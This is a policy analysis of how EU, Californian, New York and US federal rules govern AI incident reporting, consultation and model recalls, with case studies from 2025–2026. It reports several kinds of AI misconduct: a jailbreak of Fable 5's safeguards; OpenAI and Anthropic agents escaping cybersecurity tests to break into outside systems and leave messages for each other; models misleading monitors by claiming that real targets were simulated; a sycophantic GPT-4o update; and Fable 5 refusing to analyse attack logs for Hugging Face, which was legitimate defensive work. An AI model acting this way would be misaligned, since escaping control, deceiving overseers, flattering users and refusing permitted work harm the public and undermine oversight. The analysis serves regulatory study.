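In the invented Friday evening case, nobody has yet used the jailbreak to hurt anyone, so the developer probably has no serious incident to report. The Code might still require the developer to tell the AI Office about the jailbreak eventually. Signatories must update their safety report on a model if something materially undermines their reasons for considering its risks acceptable, and a failed safeguard against chemical weapons could do that. They have a "reasonable" time to write the update and five business days after finishing it to send it to the AI Office, so the AI Office might learn of the jailbreak weeks after the developer fixed it.

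### The route to a recall

The Commission's powers over models form an escalating sequence, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains. After an incident, it would run roughly like this:

1. The AI Office learns about the problem. The developer may report it, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts may issue an alert, or a company that builds on the model may complain.
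2. The Commission requests documents and other information under Article 91. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.
3. If the answers are not enough, or the panel has issued an alert, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can do this itself or appoint independent experts.
4. The AI Office may hold another structured dialogue, this time about what the developer should change. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
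5. Otherwise, the Commission can request measures under Article 93, up to withdrawing or recalling the model.
6. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. It must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. In practice, these requests are therefore orders, though a rich enough company could choose to pay the fine and keep its model running for a while.

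The structured dialogue is the closest thing to consultation in these laws, but it differs from a duty to consult in that the regulator starts it and it concerns what the regulator might require. The European Commission's *Article 91* says only that the AI Office "may" hold one, so the Commission can skip it. Meanwhile, the developer can keep changing its model without asking.

Binding commitments spare the developer a finding that it broke the law, and they give the Commission an enforceable promise without requiring it to design the fix. If the developer breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the case. Christoph compares these commitments to the ones companies offer to end EU competition cases.

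Read literally, the European Commission's *Article 93* puts more conditions on requesting a risk-reducing measure, such as a filter, than on requesting a recall. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition. Every request must still be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably want strong evidence before it upheld a recall. Even so, a regulator in a hurry might find the harsher measure procedurally easier, whereas a staged response would make the milder one quicker.

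The evaluations could provide strong evidence because the Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, including to the weights and the servers that run the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. The detailed rules, in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect on 10 August 2026.

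Under the same rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest. These measures can include keeping a model off the EU market. The Commission needs only a provisional finding that the developer has broken the Act.

This power has two weaknesses. The Act does not mention interim measures for models, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had not granted. The power also depends on a breach, and a model can turn out to be dangerous even if its developer followed every rule. Article 55 includes a broad duty to reduce systemic risks, so the Commission could probably allege a breach of that duty, but it would have to do so before it knew much about the problem.

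### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

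By then the Commission was already dealing with several incidents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials said both companies had informed them before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The notification rules seem to have worked in these cases, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to notify it.

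They worked less well for two earlier incidents, which outside researchers revealed. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German-language site for software developers, as a message board. They stored results there, left hints for later agents and in some cases tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

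It is unclear whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki incident. On 7 September a Commission spokesman, answering questions about the wiki, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when. ABC Color took this to mean a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki incident. The spokesman may have been referring to the Hugging Face report.

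The other incident involved RubyGems, an online software registry. On 11 September researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attacks. The Commission told Euractiv it knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

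That does not prove that OpenAI broke the law, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and it isn't clear that anyone suffered serious harm. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly. The RubyGems case shows why it is hard to rely on a duty to notify that applies only after serious harm. A failed attack can reveal as much about a model as a successful one, and the regulator may hear about it from someone other than the developer.

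Also on 11 September, the Commission's spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models in extreme cases, and that it was time for developers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered a recall unlikely but noted that the Commission had not previously raised one publicly in connection with specific incidents. He advised software teams to make it easy to switch models.

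In October the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control.

Most recently, on 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had therefore reached the second of the six steps about five months after the Hugging Face attack. Its record with an earlier law, the Digital Services Act, also suggests a slow process. Christoph notes that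 the Commission opened several cases against large online platforms in that law's first year of enforcement, but that none produced a fine that year.

The Commission told Euractiv that it was talking to OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models, though no law required the companies to discuss these plans. A formal duty would mainly affect developers that are less willing to talk, and would let the Commission insist on seeing a plan before the developer carried it out.

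### Tests before release

The proceedings could fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins all happened during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts think the Act does not apply to these incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argued that the escapes could show that the companies had failed to assess risks properly.

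The Commission's case may be stronger for some models than for others. According to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, the Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not yet released. The exemption fits the unreleased model better. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the attack, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. A developer would have a better argument for not reporting an incident that involved only unreleased models, even though it might be about to release the same model to millions of people.

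### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

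The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
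- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The first three categories require actual harm, so California's definition is narrower than the EU's in most respects. But the fourth requires developers to report sufficiently alarming deception even if it harms no one, which the EU definition does not cover. The jailbreak in the Friday evening case would not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents' conduct counted as deceiving OpenAI.

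A Californian report can be much shorter than a European one. The developer has to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report does not have to include any corrective action, so the state may not learn how the developer plans to fix the problem.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which the largest developers could easily afford. A company that promised in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions could therefore face a penalty for breaking that promise, but it can change the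 framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, and its incident rules differ mainly in requiring faster reporting. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

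The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban.

Neither state's law requires developers to consult anyone about a fix or lets the agency that receives the reports order a model off the market. A state that wants more than the penalties in these laws has to sue on other grounds, as California did with OpenAI in November 2026. The federal order that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026 relied on export controls, which Congress did not write with deployed AI models in mind.

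### The laws compared

| Law | Duty to notify | Duty to consult | Prior consent | Power to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, within 2 to 15 days, and before any investigation that could alter evidence; unlikely to matter before December 2027 | No | No, but a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment | Yes, under Article 79, which already covers any risky AI system |
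| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes, "without undue delay"; within 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code | No; the AI Office may choose to hold a dialogue | No | Yes, through requests backed by fines, or interim measures in urgent cases |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, within 72 hours | No | No | No |

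## What happened when the US government forced two Anthropic models offline?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. No law required the government and the company to consult each other first, and they give conflicting accounts of what they said to each other that day.

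### A voluntary framework, then an order

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section on the framework stated that it did not require a licence or clearance for new models. But the order left agencies' existing legal powers intact, including export controls.

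Three days later, a national security memorandum went further for models the government itself uses. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the memorandum directs security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system their missions depend on. A developer that found a dangerous fault in such a system would therefore need approval before repairing or withdrawing it.

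Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for Project Glasswing partners. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. A source in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the government had approved the release.

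Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials.

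The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday. By about 10 pm both models were offline, little more than a day after Jassy's call.

On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic's timeline contradicts reports on some websites of a return around 18 June. In a letter of that date, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress complained to Lutnick about the model's "continued unavailability".

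### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can send one to tell a single company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the Anthropic case as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

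Formally, Commerce required Anthropic to obtain its consent, in the form of a licence, before serving foreign nationals. In practice, the letter amounted to an order to withdraw both models.

US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A Canadian on a work visa in Seattle and Anthropic's foreign staff therefore counted the same as a user in Toronto. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties.

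Lutnick apparently wanted a complete shutdown. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

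Neither fits easily. The regulation is about particular countries, but the order covered users from every country, including close allies. It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

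The government could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its replies (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed export rule exempts compiled software even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic, and suggests that an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might itself count as controlled technology. Even then, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak before it could justify banning all foreign use.

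Commerce also had to follow very little procedure. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, applications for export licences normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. According to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, the company dropped the case once the models were back online. The court therefore never ruled on whether the Commerce Department had the authority to issue the order.

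### Was Anthropic warned?

The government's version comes mostly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was previously the White House's lead AI adviser. Sacks wrote in a post on 13 June that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior White House official told Politico, in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

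A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. In a statement that evening, Anthropic said the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

These accounts are more compatible than they seemed in the public argument. More than four hours passed between the 1 pm call and the letter, long enough for the hours of talks that officials describe, although one official said the talks began earlier that day. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it knew the technique even if nobody had explained why the government thought it so dangerous. Politico reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, which Sacks could reasonably call a refusal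 and Anthropic a request for evidence.

On 18 June, the four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick when the government first raised its concern, whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and whether the company had received the facts and a chance to respond. These were the right questions, but Kessler's testimony a month later did not settle them. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the Commerce Department was responsible for such evaluations.

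### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argues that other models could do the same thing. It found in tests that three less capable models, including one from a rival American company and one from China, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's first statement described only minor, known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code.

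Many specialists sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. However, Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, which also ran the comparison tests itself.

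Officials were more worried about the model's underlying abilities than about the particular bugs. One told Axios that they did not regard other models as national security threats because none reached the level of Mythos. On this view, it matters little that weaker models could find the same bugs, because if one prompt gets past the safeguards, another might give users access to abilities that no other public model has.

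Anthropic replied that its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A technique can get some of those requests through without unblocking the dangerous ones, which the company says happened here. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Amazon's finding alone cannot show who was right, because it establishes only that requests within the safety margin got through. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but gave no results.

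The government may have had other reasons to act. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and Semafor reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China.

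The Pentagon also had an earlier dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply chain risk earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the June order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government published no criteria for its decision, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted.

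### The terms of return

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. That figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle others. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

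The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. If the company is right that the jailbreak only allowed routine defensive work, the government insisted on a fix that made the product worse for legitimate programmers and did little to hinder attackers.

Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that both the company's old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Both accounts could be true if the testers thought well of the safeguards overall but still wanted this technique blocked.

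The models' return also came with promises. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three. Anthropic announced others itself.

| Commitment | Where it appears | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks | Lutnick's letter | Commerce may reimpose controls if Anthropic breaks it |
| Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Lutnick's letter | Same |
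| Report malicious activity to the government | Lutnick's letter | Same |
| Give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards for testing | Anthropic's announcement | Voluntary |
| Notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the fixes for testing | Anthropic's announcement | Voluntary, with no fixed deadline |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic's announcement | Voluntary |
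| Help develop a shared security standard for developers | Anthropic's announcement | Voluntary |

Anthropic agreed to the first three without a statute requiring them, but it can hardly treat them as optional, because Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments or if circumstances change. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for bringing them back and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The European Commission can also hold a developer to promises about a model, but only through a procedure set out in law.

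The order has made the June framework look less voluntary to other developers. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. By the end of June, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

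### Who consulted whom

A duty to consult would probably have made no difference before the order, because Anthropic did not think corrective action was needed and so had nothing to propose. A duty to notify might not have applied, since Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm. The government learned of the problem because Amazon voluntarily reported it.

The two sides disagreed about whether to correct the model at all. Consultation can narrow such disagreements, but someone still has to decide. The government's power to issue orders therefore matters more here than any duty on the developer, and the main question is what the government owes the company before and after using that power. The FDA, and national regulators under the EU AI Act, must normally hear from a company before issuing an order. Lutnick's letter came after an afternoon of calls, or at most a day.

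Anthropic and the government consulted much more once the models were offline. Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that negotiations had reached an impasse by Tuesday, but the talks later resumed. According to a source quoted by Axios, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went line by line with government specialists through how the models behave under stress. CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first changes, so it made more, and the heads of several agencies approved them in turn.

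The models needed prior consent to return to service, much as a British nuclear site does after the regulator has ordered it to shut down. This gave government testers a close look at the safeguards, which a regulator with two days to comment on a draft notice could not get. But nobody had said in advance which agencies had to agree or what would satisfy them. The members of Congress had to ask Lutnick who could decide to restore access. One of Axios' sources said far more agencies took part than a single technical issue would normally involve.

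### Narrower steps

Lutnick's letter of 26 June is good evidence that the original order could have been narrower. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, the organisations on the approved list and those organisations' foreign staff. If the 12 June order had included the same exemptions, those organisations could have kept using Mythos 5 for defence. The exemptions would also have removed the risk, which Rozenshtein pointed out, that the order might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

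The Commerce Department could also have restricted Fable 5 alone. Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards, and Mythos 5 was never meant to have all of them. Leaving Mythos 5 online would have made sense if officials were worried only about the jailbreak, but not if they believed Mythos had already reached China.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had made a much smaller correction without being ordered to. The government asked it to cut off one telecoms company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly.

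Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier, and kept Fable 5 running for everything else. This would have been imperfect, because it relied on filters to recognise those requests and the jailbreak had got past them, but it might have been enough to avoid the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

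Even if officials thought that only a full shutdown was safe, they could have limited how long it lasted. Commerce could have set the order to expire after a few days unless the department renewed it with written reasons, as US bank regulators must do when they keep a failing bank open. The order would have taken effect just as fast on the Friday night, and Anthropic would have had something definite to answer the following week. For the longer term, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it in a temporary category of its control list, so that every developer would know what they are.

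### Anthropic's call for a statutory process

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government power to block models that this testing showed to be unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". When the models returned, Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" with rules that applied equally to all frontier developers.

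Sacks considered the company's behaviour inconsistent because it had lobbied for regulators to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon and then dismissed a bypass of its safeguards. But Amodei's proposal would have helped with the central dispute in June, since an independent tester could have told both sides whether the jailbreak unlocked any capabilities that weaker models lacked. The tester would have needed access to the model and would have had to answer within hours, and Congress would still have had to decide what happened to the model during the testing.

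The June case is a poor guide to how often or how well a government would use such a power. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, the jailbreak was probably minor, and both models were hosted, so the company could switch them off in an evening. If someone had used the same technique to attack a hospital that weekend, critics would probably have faulted officials for spending Friday afternoon arguing with Anthropic.

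## Would consulting first make fixes too slow?

Consulting a regulator first would make urgent fixes too slow, unless the developer could restrict the model while waiting for a reply. Slower work, such as retraining or retiring a model, leaves time for the regulator to comment. In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem.

### What an hour of waiting costs

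Waiting for a regulator's comments costs roughly p × h × t:

- p is the chance that the fault is real
- h is the harm a real fault does each hour
- t is the number of hours that consultation adds

In return, the company gains r × L:

- r is how much the comments reduce the chance of a wrong action
- L is the cost of a wrong action

Consulting is worthwhile as long as its benefit outweighs the harm from delay, so the break-even wait is t = (r × L) ÷ (p × h).

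In the invented Friday evening case, nobody knows yet whether the model's answers about toxic chemicals would work. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that they would, and that if so, leaving the gap open does $2 million of harm an hour. A wrong action, such as withdrawing the whole model when a filter would have been enough or trusting a filter that misses most rewordings, would cost $50 million. The regulator's comments would lower the chance of such a mistake by 20 percentage points.

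Waiting then costs 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000 an hour, and consulting gains 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million. The cost of waiting reaches that gain after about 17 hours, at noon on Saturday. Consulting could be worthwhile if the regulator had someone on call that night. If nobody read the message until nine on Monday morning, the wait would have cost about $37 million.

But the company can reduce the harm while it waits. If it switches on a filter that cuts the harm by 90 percent, waiting costs only $60,000 an hour, and the break-even wait rises to about 167 hours, just under a week. Even a regulator that kept the proposal until Tuesday evening, as the EU's guidance on medical devices would allow, would reply in time.

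The filter also blocks legitimate chemists, whether or not the fault is real. If this cost $40,000 an hour, the break-even would fall to 100 hours. Above $540,000 an hour, the filter would do more harm than it prevented. Filters can also block the people they are meant to protect. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company asked Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model to analyse the attack logs. According to Tom's Hardware, both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model.

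A real company would have to guess most of these figures. If the harm were $20 million an hour instead of $2 million, the unfiltered break-even would fall to 100 minutes. A duty that depended on such estimates would encourage companies to pick convenient ones. It would be simpler to let a developer apply any reversible restriction at once, then consult on what should replace it.

### What the calculation leaves out

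An average harm per hour can hide the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose that, if the fault is real, each hour also brings a one in 10,000 chance of a poisoning that does $100 billion of damage. That adds $10 million to the hourly harm and cuts the break-even wait from 17 hours to less than three. Many people would pay more than the average cost to avoid a mass poisoning, which shortens the acceptable wait further. A wrong correction can also kill people, for instance if a hospital loses a system it relies on. But a poisoning can't be undone, whereas a developer can usually lift a restriction within hours.

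The harm also changes over time. It may be close to zero while only the researcher knows about the jailbreak, then rise sharply when someone posts it online. A developer that starts consulting while the harm is low must therefore be free to apply the fix without waiting any longer if the harm rises.

In other cases the calculation overstates the delay, because it should count only the time that consultation adds. If retraining will take two weeks, a regulator that comments in the first week may add no delay.

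A bigger problem is that the regulator may overlook the same things as the company, in which case its comments won't make a mistake less likely. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is about as expert an adviser as a developer could find. In July 2026 it ran a test in which agents had open internet access and no cyber safeguards, and some of them targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes these settings as common practice and says that AISI didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. If a developer had asked AISI in June whether such a test was safe, AISI might well have said yes.

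A regulator that relies on a company's account can also repeat the company's mistake. Anthropic found a similar weakness in some of its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of danger. They would have missed a break-in by Mythos 5 because the model had written that the real systems it was attacking were simulated. If r fell from 0.2 to 0.05 because the regulator read only the developer's report, the break-even on the Friday evening would be about four hours.

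### How quickly developers have acted

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, is the best-documented correction of a released product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model too eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and knew by Sunday that something was wrong.

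Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. This removed much of the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. A regulator could have commented during that time, but it would probably have had little to add, since OpenAI was returning to a version it had already used.

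The July 2026 incidents happened during testing, with safeguards reduced or switched off. They show how quickly an organisation can notice and stop a dangerous agent, and how much the agent can do in the meantime. They are much weaker evidence of the harm a hasty correction does to customers, because stopping a test mostly inconveniences researchers.

| Case | Problem began | Organisation noticed | First restriction |
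|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, a released product | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | That night |
| OpenAI agents, in testing | 8 July 2026 | 19 July | Five and a half hours after the alert |
| Anthropic agents, in testing | April 2026 | 23 July | The same day |
| AISI's test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | Within about an hour |

Each organisation acted within hours of realising that something was wrong, but took days or months to realise it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of its cases to April, and Anthropic later found another from January. An hour's delay for consultation can do as much damage as an hour's delay in detection, so slow detection doesn't justify slow responses from regulators. But better monitoring could cut far more time from a response than a short consultation would add.

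A delay of a few hours can allow serious harm. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control over several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. A regulator that took the full 17 hours from the Friday evening calculation would have replied too late to prevent this.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop them. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert led on-call staff to the test on 27 June, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and started to rebuild it, then resumed the tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July the agents were back on the public internet, and that weekend they broke into Hugging Face.

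A duty to consult on corrective action would not have applied on 27 June, because OpenAI was not proposing any. It could have helped on 7 July if it had covered restarting a test. OpenAI would have lost some research time by pausing for another week, but a reviewer might have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated had been leaving each other messages. OpenAI's incident leaders did not grasp how important those messages were. The reviewer probably wouldn't have found the software flaw that the agents used next, which was unknown at the time.

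After the attack became public, both companies took much longer to restart. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built new monitoring. Each company set its own conditions for restarting, and a regulator could have commented on them during the pause without delaying either company.

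Speed also made Anthropic's account somewhat less accurate. To disclose its incidents quickly, it relied on a fast automated search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which missed the January case. In July it described the break-ins as mainly an operational failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. A regulator with two days to comment would not have found the missing case, but it might have objected to taking the models at their word, which Anthropic later admitted was a mistake.

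### Saving the evidence first

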